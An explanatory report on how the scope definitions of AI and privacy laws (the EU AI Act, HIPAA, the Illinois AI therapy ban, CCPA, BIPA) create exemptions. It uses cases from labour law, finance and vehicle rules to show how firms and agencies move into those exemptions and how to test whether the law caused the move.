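# How the definitions in AI laws create exemptions, and how developers and users move into them

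## How a law decides what it covers, and what it means to go around it

The definitions in artificial intelligence (AI) laws determine which systems, companies and uses those laws cover. Congress enacted the first definition of AI in US federal law in 2018, as part of a defence act. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in 2024, and California and New York followed with laws on the most powerful models. Privacy rules that predate modern AI, some by decades, also govern many AI products.

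A law's scope is the range of things it applies to, and its boundary is the edge of that range. A covered system is a product within the scope. An exempt channel is any way to get the same result outside the scope, whether through another product, supplier, country or way of working. Lawmakers create some exempt channels on purpose and others by accident. Developers and users have moved into both kinds, sometimes because of the law and sometimes for unrelated reasons.

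### What, who, where and when

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into four parts: what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when. A single clause can set most of these. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act applied to "providers placing on the market or putting into service AI systems in the Union", where "AI systems" sets what is regulated, "providers" sets whom, and "in the Union" sets where. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market; the Act's other main role, the deployer, is whoever uses the system professionally. The draft also covered providers established outside the EU, and systems located abroad if people used their output inside the EU. The Act's duties begin in stages over several years, so a company can fall within its subject matter before any duties apply to it.

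A gap in any one part of a law's scope is enough to leave a company outside it. A model can fall outside a law because its owner is a kind of organisation the law does not cover, because it is sold outside the law's territory, or because the duty has not yet taken effect.

A law can also be over-inclusive, covering cases that its purpose does not require, or under-inclusive, missing cases that its purpose does require. Schuett finds both faults in existing definitions of AI. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating, and arguably excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals.

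Schuett adds that definitions must be precise, since European and American law both require that people can tell in advance what their duties are. But precise wording also lets companies work out how to avoid those duties. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a 2011 article by the law professor Samuel Buell, opens with this problem, observing that penalties can supply "incentive and guidance" for changing conduct to escape them.

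### Four ways to draw the line

The most obvious method is to define the technology. The final AI Act covers software and machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", provided that they infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The American defence act of 2018 offers five alternative definitions, the last of which begins with "an artificial system designed to act rationally". Drafters borrow heavily from one another, and *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four families. Unlike the other three, the family that descends from a 2019 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, defines systems by their effect on decisions about people, whatever technique they use. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, lawmakers began revising definitions based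 on capabilities, but the one based on decisions needed no update.

A threshold is a number above which duties begin. The AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training computation is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for the largest online platforms. California and New York combine computing power with revenue to separate large developers from small ones, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. A threshold is easy to state, and lawmakers can set it to cover a few companies they already have in mind.

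A law with an actor list covers only the kinds of organisation it names. The privacy rules under HIPAA, the American health-insurance law of 1996, bind "a health plan", "a health care clearinghouse" (a firm that processes medical billing data) and most doctors and hospitals. Under a list like this, whether a piece of information is covered depends more on who holds it than on how sensitive it is.

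Finally, lawmakers write carve-outs, which remove something the general definition would otherwise include. The AI Act exempts systems and models that their makers develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and it relaxes some duties for open-source work. Lawmakers did both because they wanted to protect innovation as well as health, safety and fundamental rights.

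### Five responses that are easy to confuse

A hypothetical city requires a yearly audit of any software that "ranks job applicants" but exempts academic research. A small firm sells such a tool to local employers.

A university that runs the unaudited tool on old applications to study hiring bias is using the exemption as the city council intended.

The firm might change the tool so that it sorts applicants into five coloured bands instead of ranking them, while recruiters go on interviewing the top band. This is avoision, a word that blends "avoidance" and "evasion". The law professor Leo Katz devoted part of his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains* to it, and the Kirkus Reviews notice of the book places it between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which sorts possible avoision strategies under the AI Act, counts conduct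 as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm.

If the firm kept the ranking but told the city that the tool has none, that would be evasion. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* defines tax evasion as a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, and describes a large grey area between evasion and honest payment.

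The firm might withdraw, meaning it stops selling in that city. Withdrawal complies with the law's wording and very often with its purpose too, since a tool that nobody in the city uses cannot harm applicants there. But local customers lose a product they may have valued or go looking for another supplier.

Or the firm might lobby the council to amend the law so that it covers only tools that assign "a single numerical score". If the amendment passes, the firm's unchanged product becomes lawful, and anyone who looks only at conduct after that date will find no avoidance.

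Intended use is hard to distinguish from avoision because the conduct can be identical and the difference lies in the law's purpose. Laws often have more than one purpose. The AI Act, for example, aims both to promote innovation and to protect people, so a company that arranges its work to fit the research carve-out may serve one aim while undermining the other. Observers who weigh the aims differently will disagree about what to call this. The academic literature has no settled vocabulary either, and Nussim (2019) notes in an encyclopedia entry on avoidance that the term has no clear definition.

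Yew and colleagues mention two cases that show an attempt to use an exemption can succeed or fail. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. In American patent law, several companies claimed an experimental-use defence while pursuing revenue, but the defence failed. Avoision is therefore partly a provisional label, since a court can decide that the exemption never covered the conduct and that what looked like a clever reading was a violation.

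### The arithmetic of redesign

Whether a firm goes around a law depends on what each alternative costs. In an invented example, the firm with the ranking tool earns €500,000 a year in the city.

| Option | How the cost arises (invented figures) | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Audit and paperwork | €200,000 |
| Redesign | €40,000 of engineering, plus €90,000 of profit lost because bands are less useful than ranks | €130,000 |
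| Withdraw | All profit from the city | €500,000 |
| Evade | A 10% chance of a €3 million fine | €300,000 on average |

The firm redesigns because the engineering cost and lost value total less than the cost of compliance. Small differences in the figures would change its choice. If the audit cost €100,000, the firm would comply. If the chance of detection fell to 4 per cent, evasion would cost €120,000 on average, and a firm willing to break the law would choose it over every other option.

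The choice also depends on a firm's size. A competitor with ten times the sales would lose about €900,000 in profit by redesigning, while its audit might still cost €200,000, so it would comply. Two firms can therefore respond rationally to the same provision and end up on opposite sides of the boundary.

In the estimates that Yew and colleagues collected, complying with the AI Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs, and fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. High compliance costs give a company a reason to stay outside the Act, and high fines give it a reason to do so without breaking the Act. These are upper figures, though, and they give little information about the value lost in a redesign, which decides the outcome in the example above.

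### Crowding below a threshold

The cheapest way to avoid a law with a numerical threshold is often to stay just below it. The best-known measurements of this come from French labour law, which imposes many additional duties on companies with at least 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, a company that reached that size had to set up a works council (a body of staff representatives) with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee, run a profit-sharing plan and report its employment contracts to the labour ministry every month. Collective dismissals also became more expensive.

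*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines tax data on French firms, mainly manufacturers, from 1995 to 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size rises. In France the curve has a bulge that peaks at 49 employees, then drops sharply at 50. There are few firms up to about 59 employees, after which the smooth decline resumes at a lower level than before. Firms also stayed at 49 employees more often than at nearby sizes, with 12 per cent having exactly 49 two years running, compared with 4 per cent for 47 and 2 per cent for 52.

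Their model makes the same comparison as the ranking-tool example. Suppose a manager of ability α can produce αf(n) with n workers, each paid a wage w. The firm stays at 49 when

αf(49) − 49w ≥ αf(n) − τwn − F

where n is the best size it could choose above the line, τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of each worker, and F is any fixed cost. The important detail is that τ multiplies the whole workforce. Hiring the fiftieth person makes the other 49 more expensive too, so a firm that would naturally have 52 employees does better to stop at 49, while one that would naturally have 200 pays and grows.

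Garicano and colleagues estimated τ at 1.023, which makes the duties equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The fixed cost, F, came out slightly negative, perhaps because firms that must collect better staff records also benefit from them. Together, these estimates imply that crossing the threshold costs a firm about a fifth of one worker's annual wage at first, and more with each further hire. This modest cost was enough to change the distribution of firm sizes.

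The spike at 49 employees may instead come from what firms report, since employers fill in the headcount on their tax returns themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, applied the tax form's definition of headcount to payroll records, which list every job with its start and end dates and which employers can hardly falsify without being fined. The spike disappeared in the payroll data.

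A firm-by-firm comparison of declared and actual workforce size showed that the share of firms declaring too few workers rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent right at the 50-worker threshold. Firms that really had 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless form-filling would not produce. Understating their size also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of companies with a council jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent when the declared size passed 49. Unions looking for firms without a council can usually see only the declared figure, and an incorrect figure on the tax form carries no tax penalty.

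Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They argued that workers are hard to hide and that the state employed more than two thousand inspectors. Hours and investment per worker also rose just below 50 workers, as expected if firms were holding back from hiring. This last point is weaker than it looks, because any per-worker figure also rises when firms underreport their workers. Their stronger reply is that the estimated cost depends mainly on the lower level of the whole curve above 50, and that payroll data gave a similar result.

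So the cost estimate may still hold in some form, but the best-known finding, the spike at 49, seems to be largely the result of evasion. The same problem could arise under any law whose threshold depends on a number the regulated company supplies. Companies that report numbers just below the threshold may have stayed small or may have misreported their size, and only a measure they do not control can show which.

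### Business that moves across the line

In the French case the companies themselves adjust, but customers can move too. During the financial crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that any effective regulation penalises those inside it relative to those just outside, and so causes "substitution flows towards the unregulated".

An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report on redesigning bank rules after the financial crisis, argues that effective rules lower the returns regulated banks can earn. Savers and borrowers then find better terms elsewhere, and business moves out of the regulated sector. To protect themselves, the banks open connected operations in the unregulated sector. Before 2007 these were conduits and structured investment vehicles, legally separate entities that held assets off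 the banks' books. In a crisis, money rushes back to the protected, regulated sector, and the unregulated sector has to sell assets in a hurry.

Something similar happened in Britain in the early 1970s. Regulatory and other controls on the main banks had pushed property lending towards small "fringe banks" outside the rules. When the property market collapsed in 1973, the fringe banks collapsed with it, and the Bank of England organised a rescue. Parliament then passed the Banking Act of 1979, which extended regulation to all banks.

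The appendix also argues that supervisors should worry when nobody tries to get around a rule, since the rule may be having no effect. It adds that leakage does not always defeat a rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop the most important banks from failing, it may be acceptable for someone else to make the risky loans. British regulators, for example, were relieved when foreign banks rather than British ones financed the Canary Wharf office development in London.

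Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border Problems*, add that the border between states with different laws is also porous. People can therefore get around limits on what a law covers and limits on where it applies in similar ways. How much of this carries over from finance to AI depends on how easily customers can switch. Money can move in seconds, but a hospital that has built its records around one supplier's software switches slowly, if at all.

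A product's design can also change its legal category. The Chrysler PT Cruiser, a small car of the early 2000s, counted as a truck under American fuel-economy rules because it had a flat rear floor and removable back seats. CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating* reported that cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks only 20.7. The PT Cruiser got 27, slightly below the car standard but well above the truck standard. Counting it as a truck raised Chrysler's truck average, which let the company sell more large, low-mileage vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency used a different definition for its pollution rules and still treated the PT Cruiser as a car.

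Regulators tightened the definition of a light truck in 2006. Under the old test, which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists for older models, a vehicle could qualify if removing its seats left a flat surface to the rear. The new test requires at least three rows of seats. *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* (Mayne, 2006) quotes the fuel-economy regulator's view that the PT Cruiser, unchanged, would no longer be a truck. The revision also created a new distinction. According to the Department of Energy, small sport utility vehicles with two-wheel drive stopped counting as light trucks from model year 2011, while four-wheel-drive versions of the same vehicles still did.

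### Was it the law?

None of these cases proves by itself that a law caused what happened next. It helps to check whether behaviour changed, whether there is a record of motive, and what would have happened without the law.

Testing whether a boundary changed behavior means comparing what people did before and after lawmakers drew it. This requires dates and a measure that the people concerned cannot adjust, as the French headcounts show. An old boundary is harder to test because no earlier data are available. Garicano and colleagues instead compared France with the United States, which has no bulge of firms just below 50 employees. An amendment to a law allows another test. If companies moved into an exemption because of the wording, some of them should move again when the wording changes.

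Evidence of motive might come from an internal email, a securities filing, a notice to customers or a public remark. Buell argues that courts can best identify an evasive actor by examining mental state, so such records matter beyond the history of a single product, but they need careful reading. When Chrysler was preparing the Dodge Magnum, another flat-floored car, WardsAuto reported that the company expected it to be classed as a light truck, and a vice-president observed that the PT Cruiser and minivans already were. The remark shows that Chrysler knew the rule and counted on it, but not that the rule was why it made the floor flat. Companies can also overstate a law's influence, and one that blames a new rule for withdrawing a product may also be lobbying against that rule.

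The comparison with what would have happened anyway is usually the most difficult of the three. Buyers like removable seats, so Chrysler might have fitted them under any rule. Yew and colleagues give another example. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to induce mutations, which produced similar plants outside the rules. But breeders had been doing this for decades before the EU rules, so only an increase would count as a response to them. The best comparisons use near neighbours, such as firms with 47 employees and firms with 49, or the same product in states with and without the law.

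Much of the writing on AI law does not yet meet these tests, and some of it does not claim to. Yew and colleagues said in 2025 that they had found little documented avoision under the AI Act, because the Act was new and companies were still working out their response. They supported their list of likely strategies with precedents from other fields, including the whale and seed cases, so the list is a set of predictions about what companies will do.

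## Privacy laws that list who is covered, 1996 to 2026

There is a much longer record of who falls outside American privacy law than of who falls outside the AI Act. The United States has no general privacy statute. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of organisation, such as hospitals, insurers and telephone companies, and each law lists the actors it covers. These lists mostly leave out the makers of consumer health chatbots and the brokers who sell people's location histories to government agencies.

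### The same diagnosis in a clinic and in an app

According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HIPAA covers doctors, hospitals, dentists, psychologists and pharmacies only if they send information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes cash and never files an electronic claim can be outside HIPAA.

The rules also apply to business associates, which are companies such as billing firms that handle patient information for a covered organisation. A written contract between the two must require the associate to protect the information, and the associate is directly liable for breaking some of the rules. HHS says that anyone who fits neither definition "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules".

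An app maker's status under HIPAA therefore depends on whom it works for. In guidance for developers, HHS (2016) explained that a company becomes a business associate if it creates or offers an app on behalf of a covered organisation. HIPAA protects the blood sugar readings that diabetic patients record in an app if their clinic pays a company to provide it, but not if the patients find the same app themselves in an app store.

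Records can also leave HIPAA's scope after a clinic has created them. Patients have a right to have their records sent to an app of their choice, and HHS advises that HIPAA does not protect the copy held by an app outside its list. The clinic's copy stays protected. Congress and HHS intended these transfers because they wanted patients to control their own records.

HHS could not easily add app makers to the list itself. The department says in its commentary, reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, that the definition simply repeats the organisations Congress named in the statute. Congress widened the rules in 2009 by making business associates directly liable, but it left out companies that deal only with consumers.

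### Chatbots that read medical records

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a health feature for ChatGPT that lets users upload medical records and connect services such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, a diet-tracking app. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that 40 million people a day already consulted ChatGPT about health. OpenAI promised to keep the new health information separate from other chats and not to train its models on it.

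OpenAI made the feature available across the United States in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). By then, OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures cover anyone who asks about health, so the number who have connected their medical records must be smaller, but OpenAI's totals do not show by how much.

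*OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes ChatGPT Health as OpenAI's consumer service and OpenAI for Healthcare as its version for hospitals and other providers, with tools for tasks such as medical coding. Anthropic put consumer and provider tools on one platform, Claude for Healthcare, and offered "HIPAA-ready infrastructure" for protected information.

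The companies' legal documents make the same distinction. OpenAI's *HIPAA Guide* forbids business customers to open accounts for patients, health plan members or their families. OpenAI's consumer privacy notice warns that users' information may count as "Consumer Health Data" under the laws of Washington State and Nevada. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, advises that HIPAA typically does not apply to direct-to-consumer applications such as ChatGPT Health.

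The record shows that OpenAI knows where HIPAA's coverage ends and keeps its products on separate sides of that line, but it doesn't show that OpenAI designed the consumer service to avoid the law. People were bringing test results to ChatGPT before it had a health feature, and a consumer service is the obvious product to offer them. HIPAA also predates ChatGPT by decades, so there is no way to compare OpenAI's choices before and after the law.

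Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told The Record that uploading records to ChatGPT Health strips them of HIPAA protection, "which is dangerous". She added that ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises". Her second remark is slightly too strong, because two other kinds of rule also apply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In its guide for app makers, the FTC advises that the act covers most of them even where HIPAA does not. A company that breaks a privacy promise deceives its customers. In 2023 the FTC brought cases against GoodRx, a prescription-discount service, and BetterHelp, an online counselling company, alleging that both had passed users' health information to advertising platforms such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. GoodRx agreed to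 pay $1.5 million and BetterHelp $7.8 million. A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, though the FTC can still argue that its conduct is unfair.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, applies according to the type of information rather than who holds it. It covers data that identify a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including health facts that a company infers from other data, such as a shop's guess from purchases that a customer is pregnant. It applies to companies of any size that do business in the state or aim products at its residents. A company needs consent to collect more than its service requires and a signed authorisation to sell the data, and individuals can sue. The Act excludes information that HIPAA already protects. Its protection does not extend beyond Washington, and most states have no similar law.

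### Who may offer therapy in Illinois

A list of professions can also decide who may sell a service. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) describes it as the first state statute to define and regulate the use of AI in psychotherapy.

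The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* contains two main rules. The first bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The second rule allows licensed professionals to use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it converse with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. If AI works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

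The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support (help from people who have had similar troubles) and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The self-help exemption matters most for software, because the definition of therapy could otherwise cover a meditation app, which is meant to improve people's mental health. The Express Tribune reported that wellness apps such as Calm remain legal, while services that promote themselves as always-available therapy do not, so whether an app is lawful depends partly on how it describes itself.

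The Illinois Act's list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else authorised to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Its limits on AI therefore apply to psychologists and psychiatric nurses but not to psychiatrists, who are physicians. Aldhalimi (*Governing AI for Mental Health*, 2026) points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may treat the same patient with the same software, but only the psychologist risks a penalty. Clinics that employ both must work out separate rules for them. Nevada's law, passed the same year, includes psychiatrists, while a pending New York bill would repeat the Illinois exclusion.

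Travis Gilly, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the legislature left physicians out deliberately, having just written a careful standard of consent for everyone else. He objects that people describe their anxiety and have their medication adjusted in ordinary visits to a general practitioner, where software may now be listening and writing the notes. He cites evidence that 81.6 per cent of patients agree to such note-taking when they know little about it, and 55.3 per cent when they learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved. The Act does not require physicians in Illinois to give patients that explanation.

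Read literally, the exclusion would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy to the public, because only a "licensed professional" may do so and physicians are not in that category. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant this, since the Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unlicensed and unqualified providers. Whoever enforces the Act has to read the exclusion more narrowly than it is written.

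Other boundaries in the Act are merely unclear. Szoke and colleagues ask whether a program engages in therapeutic communication if it reminds a patient about homework and praises the patient for finishing it. They also ask whether software that listens for signs of suicide risk and alerts the therapist is detecting an emotional state. The Act has no exemption for research and, as Aldhalimi notes, none for tools the federal Food and Drug Administration has approved.

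### Apps that left and apps that changed their description

The Act led to one clear withdrawal, when the makers of Ash blocked users in Illinois. They had marketed the app as the first AI designed for therapy, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In a message to the blocked users, described in an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), they blamed "misguided legislation", urged users to email their legislators, and complained that the law had left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". The makers wanted the law changed, so they had an interest in blaming it. But they blocked users in the state with the new ban and gave the ban as their reason, which is direct evidence of motive.

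The evidence that developers relabelled their products as wellness tools is weaker. Earkick, a chatbot, stayed available in Illinois. Its company had at first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word because users did and because it helped the app appear in searches. In September 2025, less than two months after the Illinois governor signed the Act, the website replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, the chief executive, called the law "very muddy" and said the app did not diagnose anyone.

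The timing fits a response to the Act. But in the same month the FTC opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies, and the Food and Drug Administration was preparing a meeting on mental health devices that use AI, so a company also had federal reasons to drop medical language. Stephan did not say which of these, if any, prompted the change.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) goes further and asserts that many products deliberately stay in the grey area of wellness to avoid strict rules, while using phrases such as "clinical-grade AI". That may well be true, but the practice may predate the Illinois Act, since medical-device rules already gave companies a reason to avoid claiming that they treat illness. To show that the Act caused relabelling, researchers would need something like a comparison of apps' descriptions before and after August 2025, in states with and without a ban.

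Ash's complaint about other chatbots has some support. Newsday reported that many of the new state laws do not cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, which many people use for therapy though their makers do not market them for it. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults, 13 per cent of whom had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Patients can leave a clinic where the law restricts AI and open an unregulated chatbot at home. Goodhart described the same movement of customers in banking, but here nobody needs to transfer any money, and the alternative is often free. It is not known how many former Ash users in Illinois switched to an unregulated chatbot.

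A careful developer may also be more exposed to the ban than a careless one, because the ban covers a company that claims to treat depression and has evidence for it, but probably not one that claims only to offer companionship. A Dartmouth College team tested the chatbot Therabot in a randomised trial, with a human watching every interaction. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who had not used it. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory led the trial, objected that Illinois offers no clear way to prove an app safe and effective.

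How far outside the Act a service falls depends on enforcement. According to the Daily Herald, the state acts on complaints, and Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department responsible, said he would look at "the letter of the law" in judging cases. When the Act took effect, it was still unclear whether a website disclaimer was enough to avoid coverage.

Other states copied the ban anyway. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Utah instead permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, forbids the sale of identifiable health data and restricts advertising. A company there therefore has less reason to leave or rename its product.

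### Phone companies and data brokers

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars companies that provide phone, email or online storage services to the public from giving customers' records to the government, including the police, without a legal order, unless an exception applies, such as an emergency or the customer's consent. The same companies may give many of these records, but not the contents of messages, to private buyers. A data broker, which collects and sells personal information, is usually not one of these providers, so the Act does not stop it from selling to a government agency.

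In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. But a weather or shopping app may collect similar information and pass it to brokers, and agencies argue that the warrant requirement does not extend to data that anyone can buy. EPIC (2026) connects this argument to the third-party doctrine, under which people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they have given to someone else. EPIC adds that federal privacy laws generally do not regulate sales of personal data to agencies.

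Federal agencies have used this channel for years. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, cites a 2020 news report that the Internal Revenue Service had used phone location data to look for suspects. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying location data that included phones in the United States, and said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. In August 2026 a coalition letter, EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), objected to a reported multi-year contract that gives Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that can combine personal records about millions of people.

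A working group commissioned by the Director of National Intelligence found that nobody in the intelligence agencies knew precisely what they had bought or how they used it, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute.

The defence memo is good evidence of motive, because the agency had considered the warrant rule and concluded that buying fell outside it. Motive is harder to establish for CLEAR, where a single search can bring together records from many sources. An agency might pay for that convenience even if it could get each record by legal order. A contract alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a purchase replaced a warrant or clerical work.

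The proposed fix is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would prohibit law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Because it restricts the buyer instead of adding brokers to the 1986 list, it would also cover purchases from new kinds of sellers. Senators Wyden and Rand Paul introduced it in 2021 with allies in the House (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, 2026). The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Montana passed its own version in 2025.

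The White House and many police bodies opposed the federal bill, according to Biometric Update's *US Senate takes up bill banning government purchase of Americans’ data*. The Biden administration argued that the bill would stop American agencies from buying data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That objection is about the brokers' freedom to sell, which the bill barely restricts.

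In 2026 supporters tried to attach the proposal to other legislation. U.S. Senate bill S. 4082 combines it with a four-year extension of a foreign-surveillance law. In May the House Appropriations Committee adopted a narrower version as an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment would bar four agencies from spending money on Americans' personal data: the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat, *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole*, 2026). This is another actor list, and all four agencies on it belong to the Justice Department, so the amendment would not affect the immigration agency's contract for CLEAR. In August the coalition was still asking two Senate committees to pass the full Act.

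### California's size thresholds

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses in nearly every trade but leaves out small ones. It applies to a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets any one of these conditions:

| Measure | Threshold in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gross annual revenue | More than $26.625 million |
| People or households whose data it buys, sells or shares in a year | 100,000 or more |
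| Share of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal data | 50 per cent or more |

The revenue threshold began at $25 million and rises with inflation every second January, next in 2027. The second threshold was originally 50,000 and included devices. A measure that voters approved in 2020 raised it to 100,000 and stopped counting devices, starting in 2023. A modest business can still reach the higher number, since a website that passes visitors' details to advertising networks needs only about 274 new Californian visitors a day to reach 100,000 in a year. The three conditions also determine which companies must follow the state's newer rules on automated decisions.

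No well-known study has tested whether companies cluster below these thresholds, as French employers appeared to do below 50 workers. Such a study would be difficult because private companies seldom publish their revenue, and only the company knows how many people's data it sells. Researchers would have to rely on each company's own count, the same weakness that Askenazy and colleagues found in the French tax forms.

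Some ways of staying below the thresholds are consistent with the law's purpose. A company that stops sharing data to stay under 100,000 people is doing what the legislature hoped for. Splitting a company in two to divide its revenue would defeat that purpose, but the Act limits this by covering an affiliate that is under common control with a covered business, shares its branding and receives its customers' data.

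### Why legislatures keep using lists

When a law lists who it covers, an organisation can find out whether the law applies to it before it acts. A clinic or agency can check whether HIPAA applies by answering the questions in the Maryland Department of Health's *Covered Entity Decision Tool*. No similar questionnaire could settle whether a friendly chatbot "improves" someone's mental health, or whether a shop's purchase records reveal an illness. Schuett's requirement that people know their duties in advance is easier to meet when a law lists occupations than when it describes effects.

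Lists also let lawmakers write rules for people whose work they understand. A therapist has training, a duty of confidentiality and a licence that can be revoked, so Illinois can make the therapist fully responsible for what the software does. Nevada leaves clinicians' misuse of AI to their licensing boards. Software companies have no such board, so a rule that relied on professional discipline would have little force against them.

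HIPAA's permissions, like its duties, are tailored to hospitals. A hospital may use patient records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking each time, because a ward could not function otherwise. Gilly objects to how much the last category already allows when clinics use AI to take notes. If Congress simply added chatbot companies to HIPAA's list of covered organizations, they might gain the same permission to use people's health conversations for their own operations, which would protect people less on this point than the consent Washington State now requires.

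Lists of covered professions fit less well as the same software spreads across professions. Aldhalimi notes that hospitals increasingly build AI into their electronic record systems, and that clinicians may not know which tools these are and may not have chosen them. Licensing boards, usually made up of practising clinicians and members of the public, may lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a tool breaks the rules.

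## The Illinois biometric law and the products built around it, 2008 to 2026

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is written around a type of information, in this case fingerprints and faces, as Washington State's health privacy law was fifteen years later. It applies to private companies in almost any trade, and the people whose data they collect can sue. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) puts the settlements paid by Meta, Google and TikTok alone at more than $800 million. With that much money at stake, companies have contested nearly every word that defines what the Act covers, and some have changed or withdrawn products.

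### A closed list and a form to sign

The Act defines biometric identifiers as only fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it does not cover software that recognises people by their walk. It also covers biometric information, which is anything "based on" an identifier and used to identify someone, so a company cannot avoid the Act by turning a fingerprint into a number. Photographs, signatures, and descriptions of tattoos, height or hair colour are not identifiers, and information derived from them is not biometric information.

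Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company. It may not sell the data. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. Compliance can therefore be easy where the company already deals with the person it scans. A company that skips these steps owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or the actual loss if that is larger, plus the winner's legal fees.

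Several exemptions depend on who holds the data or why they hold it. The Act leaves out information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. It does not apply "in any manner" to financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law of 1999. State and local agencies are exempt, as are their contractors while working for them.

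The legislature's findings explain the law's list of biometric identifiers better than they explain its exemptions. Large companies were using Chicago to test finger-scan payments in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Lawmakers observed that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. They also found the public "weary" (presumably wary) of biometrics tied to finances, and thought this deterred people from using them. The immediate prompt for the law was the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a finger-scan payment company whose customers did not know who would end up with their data. Representative Kathy Ryg, the House sponsor, raised the company's collapse in the debate.

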